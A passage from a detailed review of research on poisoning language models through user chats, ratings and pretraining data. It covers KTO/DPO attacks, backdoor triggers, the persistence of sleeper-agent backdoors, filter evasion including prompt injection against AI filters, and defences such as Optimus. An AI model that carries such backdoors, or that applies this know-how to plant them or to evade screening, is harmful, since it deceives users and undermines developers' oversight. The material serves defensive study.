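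The researchers tested two small chatbots, DD-BART and BlenderBot. When 1% of conversations contained the attacker's toxic messages, both chatbots gave toxic replies to at most 0.2% of harmless messages. At 30%, the rates reached 22.0% for DD-BART and 7.6% for BlenderBot, whose makers had trained it on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy. A backdoor needed less poisoned data, and with 10% of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 74.8% of harmless messages that contained the trigger.

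Filtering toxic text out of the training data cut DD-BART's rate from 22.0% to zero. When the attacker reworded the messages to get past such filters, the rate was 8.0%. Other chatbots played the ordinary users in all these tests, and the researchers did not study how to detect malicious accounts.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studied an attacker with almost the same powers as a chatbot user. The attacker was a paid rater who wrote prompts and chose the better of two responses. The rater tried to plant a backdoor that would make the finished model comply with any harmful request containing a secret word.

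The reward model was easy to mislead. Normally it scored the safer of two responses higher 73.3% of the time. After the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 conversations, this fell to 42.5% when the secret word was present.

To change the finished model, the attacker had to poison about 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100 conversations. The attacker can't rate responses in the last stage, reinforcement learning, because the reward model scores them. Poisoning 3% was enough if this stage lasted twice as long, or if the attacker targeted a single harmful subject. Rando and Tramèr thought even these rates might be impractical. They also assumed that nobody checked the ratings and that the developer reused the attacker's prompts in the last stage.

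### How a rating changes the probability of a response

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel and colleagues used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that learns directly from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, without a separate reward model. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) proposed the method because such ratings are cheaper and more plentiful than comparisons between two responses. In their tests on models with 1 to 30 billion weights, KTO did at least as well as a leading method based on comparisons.

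KTO compares the model in training with a fixed copy from before training began, called the reference model. Let x be the prompt and y the response. The first step is to calculate how much training has changed the probability of that response:

r = log [ P(y given x, current model) / P(y given x, reference model) ]

Let f be +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is:

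L = 1 − σ(f β (r − z₀)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

β controls how quickly the loss levels off as r grows, and Hilel and colleagues set it to 0.1. The term z₀ starts at zero and measures how far the model's responses to the prompt have drifted overall from those of the reference model. If training makes a liked response more probable through a change that also affects everything else, z₀ rises and cancels some of the gain.

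Suppose the reference model gives a certain response 20% of the time. Before training, r is zero and the loss is 0.5, whatever the rating. If the probability rose to 40% while z₀ stayed close to zero, r would be log 2, or about 0.69. The loss would be 0.483 if the response had a thumbs-up and 0.517 if it had a thumbs-down. Training reduces the loss by making liked responses more likely and disliked ones less likely.

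A single rating changes a model very little. Suppose a hypothetical model has only two possible responses to a prompt and one weight that sets their probabilities. With a step size of 1, one thumbs-up would raise the probability of the liked response from 20% to about 20.3%, and 200 in a row would raise it to about 74%. A real model has billions of weights and receives ratings on many subjects, so these figures show only how small adjustments in the same direction add up.

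The calculation applies to the prompt the attacker wrote, but other people will ask about the subject in their own words. The same weights produce the responses to all these prompts, so a change made in one conversation can carry over to another. The formula can't predict how much carries over, so the experiments had to measure it.

### What the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments found

Hilel and colleagues published the paper in July 2025 and presented a revised version at a 2026 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights. The usual training set contained 2,000 rated responses, including 200 that the attacker contributed.

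The researchers first tested an attacker who could write the model's responses. They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions, checking which of two statements the model assigned a higher probability rather than having it write an answer. The model favored invented facts about animals that don't exist in 5% of the questions before training and 97% after. When the attacker could only write prompts and rate the responses, the rate after training was 51% with one type of prompt and 65% with another.

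The table gives the main results for an attacker limited to prompts and ratings. A second training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from pairs of responses.

| Test | Method | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an invented fact from two statements | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 51–65%, up from 5% |
| Choosing false financial news from two statements | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 80.7%, up from 34% |
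| Writing insecure code | KTO | 200 of 2,000 | 60% of answers |
| Stating invented facts or false news in open-ended answers | KTO | Up to 2,000 of 5,000 | Answers mostly as before training |
| The same, with far more poison | KTO | 5,000 of 10,000 | 16% of answers |
| Choosing an invented fact from two statements | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 11% |
| Stating an invented fact in open-ended answers | DPO | 200 of 2,000 | 5% of answers |

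The false news consisted of four plausible stories about Apple, the US stock market, the Federal Reserve and unemployment. Before training, the model preferred the false story 34% of the time. The researchers attributed this to small models' tendency to make things up about finance.

The insecure code left out a standard check on an internet connection, so someone could have intercepted the data. This is the paper's most worrying result because the model wrote the flawed code in response to ordinary programming requests. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour a behaviour it has already learned than to make it accept a new fact that conflicts with its earlier training. Leaving out the check is a common shortcut, so it was probably in the model's pretraining data.

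The invented facts and false news hardly ever appeared in open-ended answers. The researchers tried ten combinations of dataset size and proportion of poisoned examples. With datasets of up to 5,000 examples, the model went back to answering as it had before training, even when the attacker had supplied 40% of the data. False content reached 16% of answers only in a preliminary run, where half of the 10,000 examples were poisoned.

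Even that 16% may include answers that didn't state the false claim outright. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for repeating the claim, and again from 0 to 1 for subtler signs of its influence. The total was 0.7 times the first score plus 0.3 times the second, and an answer counted as poisoned at 0.4 or above. An answer that scored 0.5 for repetition and 0.2 for subtler influence would have totaled 0.41 and counted as poisoned.

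Hilel and colleagues call the DPO results "comparable" to those with KTO, and conclude in the revised paper's abstract that the weakness is "not loss-specific". Their results give little support for this. KTO raised how often the model chose invented facts from 5% to at least 51%, while DPO's figure was 11%. The paper describes the 11% as "relative to" the model before training, so it could be the final rate or the increase, but the effect is much smaller than KTO's either way.

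The two versions of the paper also differ on how much data was used for two of the results. In multiple-choice tests on code, the model chose the insecure version 53% of the time. This took 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 in the original, but the usual 200 among 2,000 in the revision. In both versions, false news still won 73% of the time after the researchers added 10,000 ordinary examples. The original attributes this to 1,000 poisoned examples, whereas the revision gives a ratio of 1 to 100, which would mean only 100. The attack looks considerably easier in the revision, so these two figures are worth checking against the underlying data.

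### Choosing a false answer and volunteering it

A model can prefer a false statement in a two-way choice and still rarely produce it. Suppose that, when someone asks an open question, the model gives the false answer 3% of the time, a particular true answer 1% of the time and other answers 96% of the time. A test that compares only how likely those two answers are will always favor the false one.

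This matters especially for DPO. Its loss is −log σ(β(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the values of r for the preferred and rejected responses. The loss depends only on the difference between them, so training can reduce the loss by making the rejected response rarer without making the preferred one common.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap. The researchers used DPO to train two models on a public preference dataset, 10% of which they had poisoned to make the models speak negatively about AI. Both models learned to rank the attacker's response higher in nearly all of the poisoned training pairs, but they produced such responses much less reliably on new prompts. The paper suggests that DPO's reliance on relative preference may be one reason. But the prompts also changed from familiar to new, so part of the gap may be the difference between remembering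 examples and applying them elsewhere.

DPO doesn't prevent poisoning if the attacker has more control over the training data. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), the attacker crafted 8% of the preference data for a small model that answers questions about images. On three tasks, the model then gave the attacker's answer in 66.5%, 79.8% and 98.0% of its free-form responses. The attacker designed those training pairs, so the result doesn't show what someone could do with only a rating button.

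Hilel and colleagues also used different training settings for their multiple-choice and open-ended tests. For the multiple-choice tests, they made one pass through the data with a learning rate, or step size, of 0.0001. For the open-ended tests, they made three passes at a fifth of that rate to keep the model from collapsing, which usually means producing repetitive or meaningless text. The gentler training could explain some of the gap between the two sets of results. The multiple-choice figures are also less relevant to a real product, since no company would release a model that could no longer write properly.

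Still, people sometimes ask a chatbot to choose, such as whether a rumour is true or which of two products is better. A poisoned preference could affect those answers even if the model never mentioned the subject unprompted. The multiple-choice results are the study's best evidence about such questions, although the tests used fixed pairs of statements, not real users' wording.

### What carries over to a commercial system

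Zephyr is much smaller than a leading commercial model, and earlier studies disagree on the effect of size. Wan and colleagues found that with 100 correctly labeled poisoned examples, their smallest model (770 million weights) misjudged 24.8% of texts, less than half the larger model's rate. When they tried instead to make models fail at any task that mentioned the phrase, the smallest model's scores fell by 36.9 points and the largest model's (11 billion weights) by 25.0. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference between models with 7 and 13 billion weights. A stronger model should contain more information about real companies and markets, which may make false news harder to plant, but it has no such advantage with a product or person absent from its earlier training data.

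Hilel and colleagues also used a prompt to get GPT-5 to produce the kind of response their attacker wanted to reward. This shows that the first half of the attack can work on a much stronger model. They couldn't test the second half because they couldn't train GPT-5 on the ratings.

The simulated ordinary users are another weakness of the experiment. Their 1,800 ratings came from UltraFeedback, a public collection that Zephyr's developers had already used to train the model. The researchers chose UltraFeedback partly because they expected it to change the model very little. Real users' ratings would be new to the model and often inconsistent, and they might strengthen or weaken the attack.

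None of those ordinary ratings concerned the attacker's subjects either, so the experiments didn't test whether other users' accurate ratings would protect a popular subject. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that, when people disagree about two responses to the same prompt, a KTO update with its default weighting favours the majority's choice. (DPO can favour the minority's choice in the worst case.) The proof covers only repeated ratings of the same prompt, but it supports the idea that obscure subjects are easier to poison.

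The attacker's conversations were also partly simulated. The paper's method requires the model to generate every response that the attacker rates, but its appendix describes a script that assembled the training set from prepared prompts and statements. The researchers checked separately that the models often produced the desired responses when prompted. A real attacker would have to discard some unsuitable responses, which would take more time but probably wouldn't prevent the attack.

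Ratings also have less direct influence in a commercial system. The experiment used each rating to update the model's weights directly and then tested the model immediately, whereas OpenAI, for example, combines users' ratings with other signals, including whether an answer is correct. A reward for accuracy would discourage a false claim if the company could check it, but might not penalize insecure code that runs properly and passes the tests.

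One person could hardly supply 10% of a large company's ratings, so the results would apply to such a company only if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the total. Hundreds of ratings from one account, all promoting the same claim, should also be easy to notice if the company looks for them. The experiment included no such check, and companies don't disclose which checks they use.

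No direct replication of *LLM Hypnosis* appears to have been published by early December 2026. Related work has mostly studied attackers with different abilities. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), for example, the attacker can reverse some of the choices in an existing preference dataset but can't add new conversations. The paper notes that the effect of these reversals on the trained model is hard to predict. The most useful replication would use a larger model and new ratings from real people, and would measure how often the model includes the false claim in its answers to ordinary questions.

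## How much poisoned data is needed and whether its effect survives

Whether the *LLM Hypnosis* results matter for a large company depends on whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of examples. Most of the experiments used only 200 poisoned examples, whereas 10% of a million conversations would be 100,000.

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data mostly as a share of the training data, which made poisoning look impractical for large models. A model with 13 billion weights might train on 260 billion tokens. Even 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, roughly as much text as 2,000 novels.

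### A nearly constant number of documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues challenged the assumption that the poisoned share of the training data matters, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per weight. Through the data they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. For the two smaller sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of clean data. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

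The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured gibberish by how much perplexity rose when the trigger was present. A rise of 50 makes text noticeably worse, and the poisoned models finished training with a rise above 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its data was more than 20 times smaller.

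Souly and colleagues then tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint halfway through, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because learning the behaviour takes a certain number of separate updates.

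Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to training on conversations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whatever the size of the dataset.

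In the formulas the researchers fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as log log n, where n is the dataset size. Going from 1,000 examples to a million would therefore require the same number of extra poisoned examples as going from a million to a trillion. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so theirs describe the range they tested and can't be used to predict what would happen in a much larger system.

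The number also depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. So 250 is not a threshold for every model. The researchers also chose simple behaviours that are easy to measure, and they say more complex ones might need more data.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. It tested a model with 4 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. When 0.0005% or 0.01% of the data was poisoned, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts after all later training stages. If those percentages are shares of tokens, the lower one is about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining, so later training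 could also explain the difference.

### Why ordinary data may not dilute the poison

Hillel and colleagues found similar resistance to dilution in preference tuning. After training on 100 poisoned examples about financial news mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false story 73% of the time in multiple-choice tests, up from 34% before training. (The paper's two versions give different numbers of poisoned examples, 100 and 1,000.) With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the rate had been 80.7%. The poisoned share fell to about a tenth of its earlier level, but the increase over the starting rate only shrank from about 47 points to 39. The number of poisoned examples also halved, which could explain the drop just as well.

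This fits their hypothesis that training on clean examples changes the model in ways unrelated to the attack, and so doesn't undo the effect of the poisoned examples. More data usually means more training steps, so adding clean examples doesn't reduce the effect of each poisoned one.

Suppose each poisoned example moves the model one unit towards the attacker's goal, and each ordinary example moves it 0.01 units towards or away from that goal at random. A hundred poisoned examples move it 100 units. The effects of 10,000 ordinary examples mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of √10,000 × 0.01, or one unit. But if every ordinary example moved the model 0.01 units away from the goal, they would move it back 100 units and cancel the attack.

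How well ordinary data dilutes the poison depends on whether it consistently trains the model against the poisoned behavior. Ordinary text does little to counter poison that relies on a rare trigger, because it almost never contains that trigger.

Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a copy of the small model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. Every request for these lists included the same user name. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from another copy's output even when the text doesn't show them.

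A model trained only on the 5,000 lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for requests without that name. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a question included the name, and never when it didn't. In another test, they kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the poisoned share. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples were poisoned, and fell to zero when all of them were.

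Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the poisoned data always combined the name with the task of listing numbers. Training could associate German with the task, so the German did not appear in ordinary conversation. In the clean lists, the task appeared without the name or German, so the name became the likelier cue. Clean examples also strengthened a backdoor in an image classifier, raising its success rate from 9.8% to 60.5%.

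The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues may have created a similar contrast in their Llama experiments, because for each poisoned example they added one in which a harmful request without the trigger was refused. Ordinary conversations about a subject might therefore weaken a false claim about it but make a backdoor on the same subject more precise.

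### Beliefs and general attitudes

A false belief has no trigger, so results for backdoors may not apply to it. Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one of two rival companies, then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring that company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per weight, so their results can be used to compare similar amounts of planted text at different shares of the training data.

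The smallest model, with 65 million weights, was trained on about 260,000 planted tokens, which made up 0.01% of its training data. A model with 709 million weights was trained on about 284,000, or 0.001% of its data. The planted text raised the models' preference for the favoured company by 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points, respectively. With ten times as much planted text, the increases were 18.6 and 17.6 points. The number of planted tokens therefore predicted the effect much better than their share of the training data did, at least before instruction tuning. However, the models also differed in size, and a larger model may learn more from each example.

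Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite when they gave a model a generally favourable attitude to a subject. They fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open-weight Google model, on mixtures of clean and poisoned responses. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with twice as many of each, which kept the poisoned share at 40%.

We would expect this if the clean examples consistently opposed the poison. An attitude can affect the response to almost any open-ended request, so every neutral response teaches the model not to show it. The same should be true of a model's tone, including how much it flatters people, although this experiment didn't test flattery. The experiment also used far higher shares of poisoned data than one user could supply to a large company.

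*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found, in experiments with gibberish and language switching, that a model's sensitivity to poisoned data depended on its size and on how far training had progressed. This is another reason not to expect the same amount of poisoned data to be needed in every case.

### Poisoned counselling conversations

*Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Shang and Zhang, 2026) studied training data made of conversations. In its November 2026 scenario, two people work together to contribute counselling dialogues, one as the client and the other as the counsellor. The dialogues teach the model to recommend a particular antidepressant when the client uses a certain expression.

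The researchers fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on two collections of Chinese counselling dialogues. With 100 poisoned dialogues, the attack succeeded in 8–19% of tests. With 500 it succeeded in 82–92%, while the quality of ordinary counselling stayed about the same.

The paper's figure of less than 0.6% poisoned data counts only the individual replies that the attackers targeted. One collection combined the 500 poisoned dialogues with 4,759 clean ones and the other combined them with 2,382, so about 10% and 17% of the dialogues were poisoned. The study is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of small shares of poisoned data than the 0.6% figure suggests.

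The study also contains a hint that the attack's success doesn't depend only on the number of poisoned dialogues. In an English test, the researchers used only 137 poisoned dialogues, which matched the share in the larger Chinese collection. The attack succeeded in 95.5% of tests, compared with 44% for the same model with 200 poisoned dialogues in the Chinese collection. The share of poisoned dialogues may explain the difference, but the language and style of the conversations had also changed.

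More complicated behaviour was harder to train into the model. When the model had to follow a fixed sequence over three replies before naming the drug, 500 poisoned dialogues produced the full sequence in 57–66% of tests.

Xia and colleagues also tried to make the model steer clients towards professional help or treatment throughout longer conversations, without necessarily naming a drug. The poisoned models did so in 75–93% of replies. Clean models given the same conversations did so in 43–67%, because such advice is often natural once the subject has come up. Poisoning raised the rate by 8 to 50 percentage points, and this difference usually shrank as the conversation went on.

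The attackers in this study wrote both sides of every conversation. A chatbot user writes only one side, so the results apply more directly to companies that buy or collect dialogues from contributors.

### From a comment or a chat to the training data

Counting poisoned examples is useful only for text that reaches the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated 0.13% for public comments by multiplying the chances that a page has comments, that a planted comment survives text extraction, and that the page then passes the filters. Only 5.5% of pages passed the filters. Basic rules on things like length and repetition let through 28.8% of pages, a language filter let through 40.4% of those, and a quality filter let through 47.1% of the rest.

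The first two stages don't apply to private conversations. A chatbot user doesn't need to find a page that accepts comments, and the company already has the conversation as text, so it doesn't need a tool to separate it from the rest of a web page.

Companies describe similar filtering for chats, which removes duplicates, poor-quality content and personal information. But the 5.5% figure doesn't apply to chats. The web filters judged whole pages, which were mostly text the attacker hadn't written, and rejected many of them for reasons unrelated to the attacker's comment. A chat filter would judge a conversation that the attacker had started and directed.

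Conversations also go through steps that web comments don't. The user's settings have to permit training, unless a rating overrides them. The company then has to select the conversation, and it may replace the model's response with a better one or use only the rating. No company publishes how often conversations pass these steps. If a company used one eligible conversation in 1,000, that step alone would make a chat less likely to be included than the average attempt through a web comment. The chance could be hundreds of times higher if the company used most eligible conversations.

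### What later training removes

After pretraining, Graf and colleagues instruction-tuned each model on data that contained no planted text. For models with 0.1% of their pretraining tokens poisoned, the table shows how much the planted text had raised their preference for the favoured company, measured before and after this tuning.

| Model size | Increase before instruction tuning | Increase after | Share of effect left |
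|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

After instruction tuning, the two largest models kept less than 15% of the effect. With less planted text, the effect on the 1.3-billion-weight model was similar or smaller, but the model kept a somewhat larger proportion of it, 18% when the planted share was 0.01% and 21% when it was 0.001%. The researchers used only 20 test pairs for each of three rivalries, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance, but instruction tuning clearly removed most of the planted preference in the larger models.

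*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, by Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024), tested four kinds of attack on models with up to 7 billion weights. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of the attacks still had measurable effects after instruction and preference tuning: producing gibberish, changing the model's beliefs and revealing the prompt. The gibberish attack lasted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. The fourth attack, a backdoor for harmful requests, mostly did not last.

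The two studies therefore have conflicting results about beliefs. Souly and colleagues point out that the 2024 study trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so its larger models received less than is normal for their size. Graf and colleagues increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, but their models were smaller. Nobody has settled which result better predicts what would happen in a leading commercial model.

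Paraphrasing the data before training is a much weaker defence against plausible false claims than against backdoors. In Graf and colleagues' paraphrasing test, about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. The test also included a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, for which 70% of the harmful content survived but only 6.7% of the triggers. Without the trigger, the model has nothing to connect the harmful behaviour to, whereas a plausible false claim needs no particular wording.

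### Why some backdoors last longer than others

Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. When they put the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, later clean examples eventually reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. They also imitated safety training by teaching models to answer German questions in English. One hundred such examples cut the success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training brought it close to zero for Pythia.

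That last test made removal easier than usual, because the later training directly opposed the planted behaviour. A company that didn't know about a backdoor might have no training examples that opposed it.

Other backdoors have been harder to remove. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors into Anthropic's Claude models and found that they often survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that had learned to reason privately before answering. By contrast, Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of a planted belief. But Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after pretraining, and later training can miss a backdoor in a way that it can't miss a belief. If the trigger never appears in the later data, the model rarely shows the hidden behaviour, so training does little to change it.

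The results of *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* fit this explanation. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, the trigger worked in at least one of 32 attempts on only 0.2% of prompts straight after pretraining. That figure rose to 22.5% after instruction tuning and then changed little, to 24.2% after preference tuning and 20.0% after reinforcement learning. Testing the model straight after pretraining would have missed a backdoor that became much more effective once the model had learned to follow instructions.

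Clean training can partly remove a backdoor, but more clean training may not weaken it further. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) planted an ordinary backdoor in coding agents with 3 and 7 billion weights, and at first it worked every time. After fine-tuning on 5,000 clean examples, the success rate fell to 49% for the smaller model and 40% for the larger. After 150 steps of clean reinforcement learning following the fine-tuning, the rates were 55% and 44%.

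Whether the poisoning survives also depends on the kind of later training. Xia and colleagues gave one of their poisoned counselling models further safety training on 10,000 examples. Reinforcement learning with a safety reward model cut the immediate attack's success rate from 84% to 51%, while direct preference optimization (DPO) left it almost unchanged at 85%.

### Poisoning more than one stage

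A backdoor may leave a trace in a model's weights even after it seems to have disappeared. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned the instruction tuning of four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the examples that taught the models to refuse was enough to make the attack succeed over 90% of the time. Clean preference tuning, with either DPO or reinforcement learning using a reward model, then brought the success rate close to zero.

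Poisoning the preference data as well brought the backdoor back. With reinforcement learning, poisoning 5% of the preference choices had almost no effect if the instruction data was clean. When the instruction data was also poisoned, the same poisoning made the attack succeed on the larger models, but it still failed on the smallest. With DPO, poisoning the preferences could work alone, but it took less poisoned data if the instruction data had already been poisoned.

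Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference tuning had deactivated the backdoor without erasing it. In a third arrangement, they placed a clean DPO stage between poisoned instruction tuning and poisoned reinforcement learning. The clean stage largely suppressed the original backdoor, and the later poisoning did not restore it. Clean training can therefore offer lasting protection in some sequences but not others.

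This matters for a company that uses conversations in several stages of training, because the same people could influence more than one stage. Testing the safety of each stage separately might not reveal a problem. But part of Sanderson and colleagues' attack required writing harmful responses for the instruction data, which a chatbot user can't do.

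## Screening conversations and testing the updated model

A company can try to keep poisoned conversations out of its training data, limit their effect during training, or detect that effect before release. Most of the evidence about these defences comes from research on small models.

### Limits on accounts and copied text

The simplest protection is a cap on how many conversations or ratings each account can contribute. Most of the *LLM Hypnosis* attacks used 200 rated responses, so an attacker would need 20 accounts if the cap were ten per account. The cap also reduces the influence of honest people who give a lot of careful feedback.

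One person can open 20 free accounts without much difficulty. To catch this, a company could look for accounts that share a network address, signed up at about the same time or reward the same unusual claim. But a class of students working on one assignment might look much the same. No study published by early December 2026 appears to measure how well such checks protect a chatbot's training data.

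Removing duplicates doesn't stop an attacker who rewords the same text. When Hillel and colleagues varied the wording of their prompts, the attack worked at least as well. A stricter filter could also remove similar conversations, but it would discard many honest ones about popular subjects, including some with accurate ratings that would have worked against the attacker's.

### Weighting users by reliability

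People who mislead a model once often do it again, so their other messages may help identify them. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They trained a small classifier on 200 messages that simulated users had labelled as safe or unsafe, with about ten messages per user. Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

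The classifier's error rate was 4% when all the users were helpers and 31% when half were trolls. To find suspicious labels, the researchers trained models on parts of the data and compared their predictions with the labels on the rest. Removing each message whose label disagreed with the prediction cut the error rate to 19%. Removing all messages from users with many disagreements cut it only to 23%, partly because this also discarded the trolls' correct labels. Combining the two methods gave 12%, compared with 8% for perfect removal of the trolls' data.

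Only 54% of the messages the combined method removed were troll messages, and when there were no trolls, the method raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

No method helped against users who sent only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. The error rate was 21% with no defence and 28% with the combined method. The data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind for the models to learn from. An attacker who promotes a claim that nobody else discusses would create the same problem.

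The researchers also examined real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a public Meta chatbot. Paid raters judged 31% of the users' messages to be of poor quality. Considering a user's other messages helped identify the bad ones better than judging each message alone. However, an attacker who knew about this check could use each account honestly most of the time. That would take longer and require more accounts, but each account would look much more reliable than those of the trolls in the study.

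### Filtering toxic conversations

Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues found in *Optimus* (2026) that even a good filter can leave enough toxic text to affect the model. They fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, on 40,000 conversation examples, 12,000 of them offensive. In a second test, 10% of the examples contained subtler harm, such as replies that agreed with an insult or ignored someone's distress.

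The researchers' best filter was another copy of Llama-2-Chat that they asked whether each conversation was safe to continue. Commercial filters did worse. OpenAI's moderation service caught 37% of the replies that ignored distress, and Google's Perspective caught 20%.

Optimus, the researchers' own method, replaces each reply the filter flags with a harmless one and fine-tunes the model on the edited data. It then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the replacement to the original. The table shows how often the chatbot replied harmfully to harmful messages.

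| Training data and defence | Offensive text | Subtler harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 8.8% | 13.1% |
| Poisoned data, no defence | 50.8% | 59.6% |
| Poisoned data, best filter only | 28.2% | 44.1% |
| Poisoned data, Optimus with the same filter | 1.2% | 3.2% |

Optimus roughly doubled the training time, from 1.2 to 2.5 hours, not counting the time to write the replacement replies. It still needs a filter that catches a reasonable portion of the harmful text. When the researchers made the filter miss 85% of the most common kind of subtle harm, the chatbot gave harmful replies 46% of the time.

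Cheruvu and colleagues also repeated the attack by Weeks and colleagues on a chatbot that keeps learning from its users, using toxic messages written to evade filters. Without a defence, the chatbot gave toxic replies to 54.8% of toxic messages. The filter from the original study reduced this to 18.1%, and Optimus to 0.6%.

### Why plausible false claims are harder to filter

A filter can often recognise a toxic message from the text alone, but a false claim about a product may be polite, relevant and well written. Detecting it requires accurate information about the product, which may not be available if the subject is obscure. Deleting every conversation that contains a false statement would also remove fiction, jokes and questions about rumours. Optimus wouldn't solve the detection problem, because it also has to identify a bad reply before replacing it. Insecure code is somewhat easier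 to catch, since automated scanners recognise many common flaws.

A company could instead look for signs of the attack. The prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* had an unusual structure that a filter could learn to recognise, though an attacker might find prompts that work without it.

Some poisoned text has no visible sign of the attack. Draganov and colleagues trained models to favour a subject, using responses from which they had removed every reference to it. A language model given a full description of the attack flagged only 1.4–5.8% of the poisoned examples, while the researchers' basic filters flagged 3.6–7.8% of clean ones. Having another model rewrite every response usually weakened the attack but did not reliably stop it. The attack requires control of the training responses, which chatbot users don't have. The researchers didn't test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

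### Attacks on the filter itself

A language model used as a filter receives the suspicious text in its context, so a prompt injection in that text can target the filter. The page selling "military glasses" apparently included one aimed at an AI ad checker.

Cheruvu and colleagues tested two such attacks on their Llama filter. In one, a program with full access to the filter searched for text that would make it approve toxic conversations. Adding this text lowered the filter's detection rate for toxic examples by 52 percentage points. Optimus still kept the chatbot's rate of harmful replies to 7.9%, because it could learn from the examples the filter still caught. A chatbot user wouldn't normally have full access to a company's filter.

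The other attack, a simple handwritten instruction, failed because the researchers had placed their own instructions after the text to be judged. Without that precaution, the share caught would have fallen by 38 percentage points.

Some filters avoid this problem by comparing new data with a set of trusted examples, but those examples have to be clean. *SAGE* (2026) cites research in which five such defences stopped working when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A company that took its trusted examples from the user conversations it was screening could therefore make its filter ineffective.

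### Limiting how far the model can move

Preference tuning usually discourages the model from moving far from the reference model, the copy saved before training. A common measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt, it is the sum over all possible responses y of:

P(y, new model) × log [ P(y, new model) / P(y, reference model) ]

The result is zero if the two models have the same probability of giving each response. Both training methods in *LLM Hypnosis* used this measure to discourage the model from changing, but the attack still had an effect.

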